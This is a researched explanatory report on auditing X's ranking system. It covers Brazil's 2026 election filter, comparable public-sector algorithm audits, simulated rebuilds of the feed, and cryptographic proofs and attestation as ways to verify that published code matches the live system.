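Readers of the code also cannot examine most of Phoenix itself. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* notes that, according to X's documentation, the live model has more layers than the published one, but X does not say how many. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, adds that X replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99 and withheld the code that builds each user's history of actions. Phoenix makes its predictions from that history, so readers reach a dead end near the centre of the new system that the old list does not include.

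### What an auditor should request

Tracing a harm to a mechanism could matter in court. US and EU law both protect platforms from liability for much of what their users post, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection does not extend to a platform's own design decisions, such as a boost for paying accounts. The question is unsettled in the United States, where the Supreme Court declined in 2023 to decide whether the protection covers algorithmic recommendations.

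They treat their dead-ends as a list of requests that researchers could make under EU law. For any release of ranking code, they want four things:

- the prompts, training objectives and per-label error rates of each language-model component
- the live values of the settings, including those that differ between experiments
- a list of which code the product actually uses
- new versions whenever the live system changes

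X's August release went a long way towards the second, and its more frequent updates since then help with the fourth. Withholding the prompts rules out the first.

Their other requests concern mechanisms they could not measure. For the political labels, an auditor should ask for the live setting of the logging switch, the names of the systems that read the logs, and a sample of stored labels. For evergreen content, the auditor should ask for the selection criteria, the live settings of the switches, and a sample of the chosen items.

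For paid verification, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the model's scores on matched posts with subscriber status switched on and off. X could produce these scores without handing over the model, and comparing them would measure the effect of that one input. The comparison could still understate the full advantage of paying, because the 2025 code also gives the model a separate reputation score, and the calculation of that score gives verified accounts the highest possible starting value.

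## When has published code let outsiders catch a fault?

Bekavac and Mayer described many of X's mechanisms but could not show that any of them broke a rule. Sleeping Giants Brasil, a Brazilian campaign group, found a violation in August 2026, one week into an election campaign. It compared a list in X's public code with a register kept by Brazil's electoral court and found that X had left out most of the accounts the list was supposed to include.

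### The rule and the filter

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court sets the rules for campaigns and judges disputes over them. In February 2024 it approved a rule to stop large technology companies from swaying elections towards particular candidates, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Atacada pelos EUA, regra do TSE evita privilégio de candidatos por algoritmos* (2026). The rule requires any service with a recommendation system to exclude candidates' profiles and posts from its recommendations. According to The Brazilian Report, the reasoning is that Brazilian electoral law treats campaign exposure as something to ration and account for, so platforms should not provide it for free.

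The duty covers the social media accounts that candidates report to the court. X tried to comply with a filter named Brazil2026ElectionFilter. When the system assembles a "For You" feed, the filter drops posts by anyone on a list of candidates' accounts unless the viewer follows the author. Anyone can still find the posts on the candidate's profile. Diário do Amapá's *X limita recomendação de candidatos e reforça controles para as Eleições 2026* (2026) dates the filter to 14 August, but according to The Brazilian Report, X switched it on two days later, when the official campaign began. X put the filter and its list in the public repository, which it had greatly expanded on 13 August.

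X Brasil, the company's local subsidiary, listed public source code among the controls on X's recommendations in its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it filed with the court. According to the plan, publishing the code lets people examine the ranking signals and confirm that no explicit factor promotes or suppresses political content.

Sarah B. Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called the filter "censorship". Renata Gil, a judge who directs the court's international affairs, replied that the court asks platforms only to stop recommending candidates to people who do not follow them, not to remove anything. An auditor can check whether X complied with the rule without deciding who is right.

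### The missing accounts

On 23 August Sleeping Giants Brasil collected the filter's list of 665 accounts and compared it with the court's database of accounts that candidates had registered. At least 1,442 registered accounts were missing, as Lourenço reported in *Após deixar 1.442 candidatos fora de filtro, X é alvo de denúncia* (2026). Even if all 665 entries were correct, the filter covered at most 32% of the accounts it should have (665 of 2,107).

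The candidates whose accounts were missing from the list stood to gain from the error. X could still recommend them to strangers, while the 665 accounts on the list had lost that reach. Some summaries have this backwards. OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes X as having excluded more than 1,500 candidates' accounts "from visibility". X had left accounts out of the filter that reduces visibility, so the OECD summary makes the candidates with an advantage look like the victims.

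An earlier article, Lourenço's *X limita alcance de candidatos, mas deixa Nikolas e aliados fora* (2026), named three of the missing candidates. Nikolas Ferreira was running for re-election as a federal deputy, Bia Kicis was running for the Senate, and Alfredo Gaspar was the running mate of the presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro. Ferreira and Kicis belong to Bolsonaro's party. Lourenço points out that these cases do not show that X chose to help anyone. Testing for that would require comparing each party's share of the missing accounts with its share of all registered accounts. Outsiders could have made this comparison because both lists were public, but Lourenço does not report one.

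X may also have left candidates off the list by accident. Brazilian candidates can register until 15 August, so a list that X drew up when it introduced the filter could have missed everyone who registered later. X would then have been careless rather than partisan, though the effect on the other candidates would be the same.

Lourenço also asked whether X was actually using the public list or kept a longer one internally. X's response is some evidence that the public list was the real one. X updated its algorithm after breaching the rule and added the missing accounts, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo* (2026). If X had kept a complete internal list, it could easily have answered the accusation, but it does not appear to have done so. This is still an inference from X's behaviour, because the public list alone could not show which list X was using.

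### "Who to follow"

Sleeping Giants Brasil had its complaint ready when it noticed that X was still suggesting candidates in "Who to follow", a panel of recommended accounts separate from the ranked posts. The group delayed its complaint for about two days to run more tests, which it documented in four technical reports using Verifact, a service that preserves web pages as evidence. The latest report covers a session on 27 August, after X had corrected the list.

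Humberto Ribeiro, the group's co-founder and legal director, said the panel suggested Ferreira, Sergio Moro and Tarcísio de Freitas during the tests. Ferreira's account came up repeatedly.

The group making the accusation ran these tests itself, and ran only a few. A few can be enough here because the rule is a flat ban, so one clear counterexample shows a breach. Most claims about a feed concern averages, such as whether one party's posts reach more users than another's, and an auditor needs many observations to rule out chance. The panel is meant to suggest accounts that the user does not yet follow, so every candidate it suggested was a potential breach. A delay in spreading the new list through X's systems might explain what the group saw on 27 August, and repeating the test a week later would have shown whether it did.

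The list in the corrected filter was complete, but it didn't show what another part of the product was doing, so someone who read only the filter would have concluded that X now complied. Live testing alone, though, would have been a poor way to find the first fault. A tester who sees one candidate in a stranger's feed learns only that the system failed for that candidate. To count 1,442 failures this way, the group would have needed each of those accounts to appear in a test feed, whereas comparing the two lists produced the number directly.

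Gil told The Brazilian Report that the electoral court opens the source code of its voting machines and also runs integrity tests on them.

### The court's order and X's reply

On 28 August Justice André Mendonça granted a request from President Lula, who was running against Bolsonaro. O Tempo's *Mendonça atende Lula e intima X a detalhar quais candidatos excluiu* reports that X had to detail which candidates it had excluded from recommendation, and the court gave the company 24 hours. Mendonça also demanded that X explain the filter's failures, according to Jornal de Brasília's *André Mendonça exige explicações do X sobre falhas no filtro de candidatos* (2026). Sleeping Giants Brasil took its own complaint to the electoral prosecutors.

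X replied that the rule had gaps and asked the court to suspend it, according to Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (31 August 2026). The court apparently did not suspend it. On 24 October, the day before the runoff, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE rejeita pedido de Lula para proibir plataformas de recomendar perfis* (2026) reported that the court had refused to bar platforms from recommending Ferreira and another Bolsonaro ally. Lula's campaign suspected that Bolsonaro was publishing joint posts with allies to get around the restrictions, which would make sense only if they still applied to him. It is unclear whether the court ever ruled on X's request or penalised the company for the August failure.

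That same week the court was dealing with an allegation from Lula's campaign that X and Meta were favouring profiles that supported Bolsonaro. Nobody could check this allegation against a list. Mendes (2026), in *X e Meta têm 24h para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento*, reports that Justice Villas Bôas Cueva gave both companies 24 hours to provide information on their use of AI, distribution criteria, advertisements and automatic translation. X's ranking code had been public for months by then, but outsiders could not use it to settle the allegation, because how much a ranking system favours one side depends on its trained model and on what people do with the posts.

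### Why the comparison worked

The rule left little room for argument because compliance depended on whether the accounts that candidates had registered appeared in the filter. If the court had instead asked platforms to avoid "unfair" amplification, X could have disputed what that meant.

The filter was also unusually easy to read. Unlike the neural network that scores posts, it relied on a plain-text list of accounts, so a reader could predict its result for any author without running anything. X had no privacy reason to withhold the list, because candidates' official accounts are public. Under Bekavac and Mayer's scheme, the filter would count as fully inspectable, but few of the components they most wanted to study fell into that category.

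The register mattered as much as the code, because without knowing how many accounts there should be, no one could tell that 665 was too few. Candidates had supplied the register's entries to the court, so X's omissions could not carry over into it. Judging by the compliance plan, a check by X itself might have missed them. One of the plan's controls, a list of candidates' accounts for monitoring, counts as active once X has loaded the final account names, so a list missing two-thirds of the accounts could pass a check like that.

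Publicity and the court each gave X a reason to respond. X corrected the list before Mendonça's order, so the finding and the prospect of a complaint may have been enough to get the first fault fixed. The court's power mattered more for the remaining questions, since a campaign group cannot compel X to explain how the omission happened.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture originally built it. The model ran 315 facts about each person through several hundred decision trees to produce a risk score, and the city investigated people with high scores.

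Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED spent months negotiating for access under freedom-of-information law. They obtained the code, the trained model file, and the city's training data, which covered about 12,700 past investigations. Constantaras, Geiger, Braun and colleagues (2023) describe the results in WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

With these materials they could rebuild the system and run it themselves. They took an imaginary person's profile, changed one characteristic, and compared the two scores. Because everything else in the profile stayed the same, any difference came from that characteristic. Being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch raised the score. Nobody can run this test on X's feed, because the trained model is missing and a user's history is part of the input.

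Caseworkers could write remarks about a recipient, but the code showed that the program used only whether a remark existed. A compliment and a criticism therefore had the same effect. Someone who could only submit profiles and read scores might have noticed that remarks affected the score without learning that the program ignored their content.

The journalists concluded that the system was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The finding on ethnicity needs careful reading, because the model could disadvantage migrants without a field for ethnicity, largely through data on language skills. The training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, so it could not show how often fraud occurred among everyone else.

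Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after the city's own audit office warned that some of its data could produce biased results, so the investigation did not cause the suspension. The journalists added a public demonstration of how the bias worked, with results that other people could examine.

### New York's DNA software

New York City's medical examiner's office developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse DNA samples that mix material from several people. The tool calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sample if the suspect had contributed to it, divided by the probability if an unrelated person had instead. It calculated this ratio for each tested location on the DNA and multiplied the results.

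Defence lawyers spent years asking to have an expert review the program. In 2016 the federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to give the program's source code to the defence in a gun case, *United States v. Johnson*. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the office had not disclosed. Kirchner (2017) reported this for ProPublica in *Thousands of Criminal Cases in New York Relied on Disputed DNA Testing Techniques*.

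The function removed some locations from the calculation. At each location, people carry different genetic variants, some much more common than others. If the variants in the sample together accounted for at least 97% of those in the population, the program dropped that location. Nearly anyone could match such a sample, but in the rare case that a suspect did not, the program ignored the mismatch.

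Suppose, with invented numbers, that three locations give ratios of 10, 8 and 0.05. The first two point towards the suspect and the third points strongly away. Their product is 4, which is weak evidence. If the program drops the third location, the product is 80. The jury then hears a number twenty times as large and has no way of knowing that the program discarded the evidence in the suspect's favour.

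Adams showed that the function existed, but not how much it mattered. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured its effect on samples from the office's own validation study. The function was triggered in 104 of 439 samples (23.7%) and skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. The researchers could tell this because the laboratory had prepared the samples and knew whose DNA each contained.

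By then the office had used the tool in more than 1,300 criminal cases. It defended the tool's science, though it had replaced the software in 2017. The validation results show that the program the office ran in criminal cases differed from the method it had described, and that the difference could hurt innocent people, but they do not identify any particular wrongful conviction. ProPublica asked the court to release the code to everyone, and Caproni agreed in October 2017.

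### What most ranking code lacks

| | Brazil | Rotterdam | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| How outsiders got access | X published the filter | Freedom-of-information requests | A judge's order |
| What they could examine | Filter code and its list of accounts | Code, trained model and training data | Full source code, later with validation samples |
| What they compared | The list with the court's register | Scores for people who differed in one respect | The program with the method the office had described |
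| What they ran | The live service | The model | The program, on samples of known origin |
| Fault | At least 1,442 accounts missing, and suggestions continuing elsewhere | Higher scores for women, parents and people with weak Dutch | An undisclosed step that dropped evidence |
| When they found it | One week into the campaign | After the city had stopped using the model | About five years into use |

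In each case, outsiders could compare the system with a standard that its operator could not change to suit the result. Most ranking code has no such standard. X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, and no law or promise sets the correct number. The 2023 boost for Twitter's paying subscribers came closest to having a standard, because readers could compare the code with what the company told subscribers on its own page.

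The outsiders also had the part of the system that contained the fault. With Rotterdam's code but not its model file, the journalists would have known which facts went into the model but not what it did with them, much as readers of X's code did in January 2026. In New York the function was in the program itself, so an expert could find it by reading the code. A ranking system's hand-written rules can be read in the same way, which is why readers of X's code have learned more about its filters and multipliers than about its predictions.

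The three systems were also smaller and more stable than a social media feed. Rotterdam's model gave the same score to the same profile, and testers could run the DNA program on the same samples with and without the disputed step. X's feed depends on what each user did a few minutes ago and on which experiment the user is in, so a tester who later gets a different result cannot easily tell whether the code, the model or the user's history changed.

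Publication had an advantage over the other two routes because outsiders didn't need permission to investigate. The journalists in Rotterdam and the defence lawyers in New York had to fight for access, and by the time they got it, the systems had already affected thousands of people. Sleeping Giants Brasil found the missing accounts six weeks before the first round of voting.

That advantage depended on X's choice to publish the list. According to The Brazilian Report, the final election rules dropped a proposal for external audits and let companies withhold specific data as trade secrets. The ban on recommending candidates applies to other platforms too, but outsiders cannot run the same comparison on a platform that keeps its filter private.

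## Can outsiders rebuild the system, or prove that the published code is what runs?

Outsiders could check X's election filter by reading its code, but checking the neural network that scores posts requires its live model weights, which X keeps private. Without them, outsiders can train a substitute network or ask X to prove what it runs.

### Building a stand-in for the feed

Researchers rebuild a ranking system by keeping the published parts that show how its components connect and filling the gaps with their own data. They can then change one part, keep the rest the same and measure the effect, which no outsider can do on the live feed.

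Li and Gao rebuilt the system Twitter published in 2023 to find out whether its scoring formula helps posts that link to unreliable websites. They used data from posts about the 2024 US election and assumed that X was still running that system.

| Part of the system | Where Li and Gao got it |
|---|---|
| Scoring formula | The 2023 release |
| Engagement weights for replies, reposts and likes | The 2023 release |
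| Engagement weight for quote posts | Their own choice (2.0), because the release has no value for it |
| Design of the neural network | The 2023 release |
| Model weights | Their own training on the election posts |
| Inputs to the network | 18 facts about the account, the post and the time of day, in place of several thousand |
| Audience that each score brings | An estimate, which they adjusted until the simulated reply counts resembled the real ones |

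The formula adds up its predictions, so a post expected to get few replies can still score well if it is expected to get many likes and reposts. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". It could help unreliable sites because their posts attract fewer replies. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts, compared with 46.4% for posts linking to mainstream news.

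Li and Gao then changed only the formula. In their preferred version, a gate cuts a post's score when its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. At the thresholds they recommend, the share of exposure going to low-credibility posts fell by 5% to 8%. They also tried 2,083 combinations of engagement weights without a gate, and 74.3% of them worsened the gap between low- and high-credibility posts. The best combination achieved about three-quarters of the gate's improvement, but it rewarded only quotes.

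They also tested X's August 2026 values, in which a quote counts as much as a reply. The gap moved by 0.8, compared with about 38 for the gate. The standard error was 0.71, so the 0.8 change could easily be due to chance. The order of the posts also hardly changed.

### How far to trust the simulation

The simulation did well on one test that Li and Gao had not tuned it to pass. Low-credibility posts received 20.6% of all views of the labelled posts on X and 22.1% in the simulation. The simulation was less accurate in reproducing how unevenly views are spread across posts. The most-viewed tenth of these posts got 98.1% of the views on X but only 82.5% in the simulation.

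This difference matters because the gate keeps the same posts in the top tenth by score and mostly reorders the middle. If the highest-scoring posts are also the most viewed, the gate would barely change what people see on X, and the 5% to 8% figure is probably too high.

Li and Gao's stand-in network also uses no information about the viewer, so it gives each post the same score for everyone. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), a study by Twitter researchers, lists the viewer's past engagement and history with the author among the inputs to the real models.

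Its predictions look odd for the same reason. The average post in the data drew 39 likes from 2,108 views, or about 2%, yet the network put the chance of a like at nearly 50% for the posts Li and Gao compared. It seems to predict whether a post will get any likes, not whether a given viewer will like it. As a result, likes and reposts supply about an eighth of the average score in the stand-in. They would supply about a third if the formula used the average engagement counts in the data. The true effect of fungibility on X could therefore be larger or smaller than the simulated one.

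The test of the 2026 values used a stand-in that predicts only four actions and leaves out all the penalties, including the one for reports, while X's August list has about sixty engagement weights. Li and Gao repeated their main analysis with a transformer, and the gate still helped, but they did not have Phoenix itself.

"Misinformation" in the paper's title means posts that link to unreliable sites, whether or not the individual claim is false. Among 400 posts that a language model had rated for accuracy, Li and Gao found that the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. They found the same pattern in 851 posts to which X's users had attached fact-checking notes. Low-credibility posts received on average only a third as many views as mainstream ones. Li and Gao therefore claim that these posts do better under X's formula than they would under a gated one, not that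 X shows them more than reliable news.

### What a rebuild can settle

Outsiders can draw some conclusions without X's model. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute described Twitter's system as a standard engagement predictor, the kind most major platforms use. In any feed that ranks posts by adding up predicted reactions, more of one reaction can make up for less of another. Li and Gao go further, proving that a scoring rule that lets likes substitute for replies at a fixed rate ranks posts exactly as some weighted sum would. A platform can therefore change the rate by adjusting its engagement weights, but it can't stop likes from substituting for replies.

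In *Skewed perspectives*, Bouchaud (2024) reached another general conclusion without rebuilding Twitter's own model. Bouchaud trained models on behavioural data donated by Twitter users to predict which posts people would engage with. A feed that maximised predicted engagement favoured posts like those the user had already engaged with and gave less prominence to other perspectives. A similar effect should appear on any platform that trains on past engagement and optimises for more of it, though its strength will depend on the platform.

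Researchers can also use a simulated feed to test audit methods. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) built a Twitter-like platform from real behavioural data and used it to evaluate methods for auditing ranking systems. Researchers who build the platform know how it works, so they can check whether an audit method gets the right answer, which nobody outside X can do with the live feed.

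Outsiders would still need the real model to determine whether X gives one party more reach, why a particular post failed, or what the August 2026 change did to people's feeds. Even the direction of a rebuild's result deserves some caution. Bekavac and Mayer cite research on academic recommender systems in which results changed materially depending on which reimplementation of a method researchers used. Li and Gao's finding held across 46 variations, but all of them were based on one simulator.

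### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Even if outsiders had the real model, they would still not know whether X was using it. The legal and computing scholars Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to hold an automated decision system to account.

They argue that disclosure is not sufficient, first because programs are hard to read. Even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do, and Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether a program has a given behaviour. With machine learning, the source code shows how the system learns but not the rule it has learned. Even people who have read the full rule may not know whether anyone applied it to them.

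It is even harder to prove that the published code is what runs when the program makes random choices. Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery the US government uses to award some visas. Even if the government published the lottery program and every applicant's details, an official could run the draw a thousand times and keep the result that favored a friend, and the list of winners would still be consistent with the code. Similarly, if X turned on the random adjustment of engagement weights in its 2025 code, many different feeds would be consistent with the published formula.

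Publication is not necessary because an operator can prove some facts about a decision without revealing how it made it. Kroll and colleagues call their basic goal "procedural regularity", which means applying the same announced rules to everyone. They want systems that let outsiders confirm that:

- the operator used the same rule for every decision
- it fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect
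- anyone with the rule and the inputs would get the same result
- nobody with an interest in the outcome controlled the random choices

They argue that designers have to build this in from the start, because the tools for adding it later are much weaker. They also accept that it has limits, since a lender could apply a discriminatory rule consistently to every applicant.

### Comparing predictions with the feed

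The simplest way to test whether published code matches a live system is to predict from the code how the system should behave, then check whether it does. This works well for hand-written rules such as the Brazilian election filter, where a single counterexample could reveal a mismatch. It works poorly for the ranking itself, because outsiders can make few exact predictions from the code without the live model. They could check that a second post by the same author tends to rank lower, but not that a particular post should come ninth.

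A mismatch is also much stronger evidence than a match. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen feeds and finds no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would have given the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one. But at Twitter's 2023 volume, 1% would still be 50 million feeds a day. A different program could also give the same results in every case the auditor checked.

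### Commitments

A company can do better by publishing a cryptographic commitment in advance, which ties it to a specific model. It runs the model's weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the model.

Commitments are useful even on their own. X could publish a fingerprint of its model weights and production configuration every day at almost no cost. If a court later obtained the model for a certain date, it could check whether the model matched the fingerprint from that date. A match would not show that X had used that model, though, because X could have committed to one model and run another.

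### One proof, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap by convincing a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Two and a half weeks after Twitter's code release, *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) proposed that Twitter use such proofs to show that a fixed model had scored a given post for a given user.

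For example, a toy model with two secret numbers, 3 and 5, multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 5, then adds the results.

1. Commit. The company publishes a fingerprint of the secret numbers.
2. Translate. Software turns the model into a grid of equations and produces two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
3. Run. For inputs of 2 and 4, the company fills in the grid: 3 × 2 = 6, 5 × 4 = 20 and 6 + 20 = 26. It reveals the inputs and the output, 26, but not the 3 or the 5.
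4. Prove. The company encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them. It then has to give their values at a point it could not choose in advance. One false line in the grid would make the values inconsistent at almost every point, so a cheat would almost certainly fail. The grid also includes the calculation of the fingerprint, which stops the company from quietly replacing the 3 with a 4.
5. Check. Anyone with the checking key, the fingerprint, the inputs and the output can verify the proof.

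In the Twitter version, the secret numbers are the model weights, the inputs are facts about the user and the post, and the outputs are the predicted probabilities. A user who suspected that Twitter was suppressing a post could ask for proofs for that post and for others in the feed, apply the engagement weights, and compare the scores. If the missing post outscored the others, something other than the ranking model had kept it out of the feed.

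Kang and colleagues published three sample proofs, each of which a laptop could check in 8.4 milliseconds. They used Twitter's published network design but did not have its model weights, so the samples prove nothing about Twitter's own feed.

### What a proof costs

Checking a zero-knowledge proof takes much less computation than producing one. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as an advantage, because a user with a weak computer can check a calculation that took a company's servers much longer. But the company still has to pay for the computing needed to produce the proofs.

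*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) reports the size of a proof for Twitter's network design and the time needed to generate and check it. Generating one proof took about six minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. The proof was under 7 kilobytes, and checking it took 22 milliseconds. At that rate, proving the scores of all 1,500 candidates for one feed would take the server more than six days. Twitter could have answered occasional challenges this way but could not have proved every feed.

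An auditor can get more from each proof by asking a narrower question. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a company proves the answer to an auditor's question about a hidden model. To look for censorship, the audit estimated where an item should rank by scoring a random sample of other items. An estimate within 5 percentage points needed 600 samples and cost $0.42, and one within 1 point needed 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. An audit that retrained the model to see how its recommendations would change cost $8,456. These figures come from a small model that recommends films to about 6,000 users, so the costs would be far higher for X.

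Proofs have since become practical for larger models. Chen and colleagues needed about an hour to produce a proof for a language model with 81 million parameters. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that a later system, zkLLM, can prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That model is 160 times as large, but zkLLM also uses faster hardware. A chatbot needs a new pass for every word or part of a word it writes, so proving a long answer would still take days.

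*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately, so that many machines can work at once. Checking all the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a summary of published figures by the company noze, notes that the researchers measured proving times for complete layers only on very small models. Their figure of about 68 seconds a layer for a model the size of the original small GPT-2 is a projection.

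Proving how a company trained a model is harder still. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training a frontier model by about 500,000. They propose that the company prove only steps an auditor picks at random. Before the auditor picks, the company would publish fingerprints of its data, starting model and intermediate results, and a separate device would record the traffic between its computers. The researchers expect this to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and think a working prototype is about three years away. Nobody has built the full system, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what frontier models can do.

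### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers the calculation but not the accuracy of its inputs. X could record a false reputation score for an author, feed it to the committed model and produce a valid proof of the low ranking that followed. Chen and colleagues say their proofs also need trusted databases or similar tools. Users could check some inputs themselves, such as which posts they had liked, but not how many other people had reported an author.

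Signing data at its source might help. *Fighting AI-generated Audio with Attested Microphones and ZK-SNARKs* (Kang, Gurkan and Rose, 2023) proposes microphones that sign each recording as they make it. A user's phone could sign each like in the same way. X could then not invent likes without controlling the phone's key, but it could still omit real ones.

The proof also covers only the ranking model. If a filter removes a post before scoring, there is no score to prove, and the user may never learn that the post existed. Kang and colleagues suggest using other cryptographic tools for the rest of the feed but did not build them. X would have to publish the same fingerprint to everyone, or it could commit to a fair model for auditors and a different one for the public.

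The proof also depends on translating the model into equations. Most of these systems work with whole numbers, while the live model uses decimals and rounds them, so the proof applies to a close copy of the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests on image models, accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points, but a tiny difference could still swap two posts with nearly equal scores. Chen and colleagues did not formally prove that their equations match the original models, and their method requires the company to reveal the network's design, which X has not fully done for the live version of Phoenix.

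Even a perfect proof that X runs the model it claims to run would not show that the model is fair. A model that had learned to rank posts in a minority language low would pass every check as long as X did run that model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could prove which data a model was trained on, but they note that this does not protect against tampered data.

### Hardware that reports its program

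Some chips can report which program they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When the chip loads a program into a protected area, it computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with the key, along with a fresh random number from the person checking, so the company cannot reuse an old report. The checker compares the signed fingerprint with one computed from the published code. Attestation avoids most of the extra computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, because the program runs more or less normally.

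Outsiders couldn't make this comparison for X because they couldn't compute the expected fingerprint. To do that, they would have to build exactly the same program from the published files, and even the August 2026 release leaves out the live model and some of the settings. X could have a reviewer compute the fingerprint from the private files, but everyone else would then have to trust that reviewer.

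X's feed comes from dozens of services on many machines. A signed report from the machine that ranks posts would not cover a filter running on another machine, so X would need to attest every service that can add, remove or reorder posts. Attestation, like a zero-knowledge proof, cannot show that the inputs are genuine or that the model is fair.

Outsiders who rely on attestation must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for agreements between countries, because only a few companies make suitable chips. They estimate that designing, certifying and installing chips specifically for verification would take six to ten years.

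## What do audits without the company's help find?

X keeps its live ranking model private, but researchers don't need the company's help to record what the feed shows people. A code release should be judged by what it adds to studies of this kind, and it is of little use to an auditor if it adds nothing.

Most audits done without the company's help compare two feeds that Twitter, later X, offered its users. The company ranked the "For You" feed, while the "Following" feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The comparison shows what the ranking system adds to a person's own choice of accounts. It covers the whole system at once, because the "For You" feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

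### Sock puppets, browser extensions and experiments

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the system shows them. They choose whom each account follows and what it clicks on, so they can make two accounts differ in only one way. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 such accounts around the 2024 US presidential election. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and Democratic politicians, thirty followed right-leaning outlets and Republican politicians, thirty followed a balanced mix, and thirty followed nobody. The accounts collected 9.79 million posts but never liked or clicked on any.

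A ranking model learns little from accounts that never react to posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the language model GPT-4o to operate 1,120 accounts. Each account had one of 14 personas, which the researchers built from census data and a survey of political types. For every post, GPT-4o decided whether someone with that persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts browsed both feeds daily from 5 to 28 November 2024.

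Browser extensions let researchers study real people who agree to install them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. An extension copied the top of each person's ranked feed while the researchers fetched that person's chronological feed from Twitter's API. Participants then rated the first ten posts from each feed, shuffled together. The study compared two feeds from the same person at the same time, so differences between people cannot explain the results.

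Researchers need a randomised experiment to learn what a feed does to its users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They paid participants up to $10 each to stay on their assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after.

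Researchers can also use an extension to run an experiment, by changing the feed before the user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X that moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. This design tests the effect of one kind of post, regardless of which part of X's system put it in the feed.

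### A lean to the right

Two more studies address whether the ranked feed favours one side. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 18 sock puppet accounts from the 2022 US midterm elections. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected, after matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

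| Study | Data from | Whose feeds | What the ranked feed showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duskin and colleagues | Autumn 2022 | 18 sock puppets | A small shift to the right, whatever the puppet's network |
| Efstratiou and colleagues | February 2023 | 376 volunteers | Right-leaning accounts reached more people, left-leaning accounts fewer |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Summer 2023 | Several hundred volunteers | Conservative posts 20% more common, liberal posts 3% |
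| Ye and colleagues | October–November 2024 | 30 sock puppets that followed nobody | Among the 20 most recommended accounts, 30% of exposure went to right-leaning ones and 13% to left-leaning ones |
| Morosini and colleagues | November 2024 | 1,120 AI-run accounts | Right-leaning posts 23% more common, no clear change for left-leaning posts |

The agreement is impressive because the methods differ so much. Twitter's own researchers reported a similar lean in 2021, before Musk bought the company. The size of the lean is harder to judge. In the data from Gauthier and colleagues, the 20% increase amounts to about three extra conservative posts in every hundred. Duskin and colleagues found that the accounts a puppet account followed affected the politics of its feed more than the ranking did.

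The result for accounts that followed nobody is the weakest of the five. These accounts had no chronological feed as a baseline, so Ye and colleagues could not tell whether right-leaning accounts were favoured by the system or simply more popular on X that autumn.

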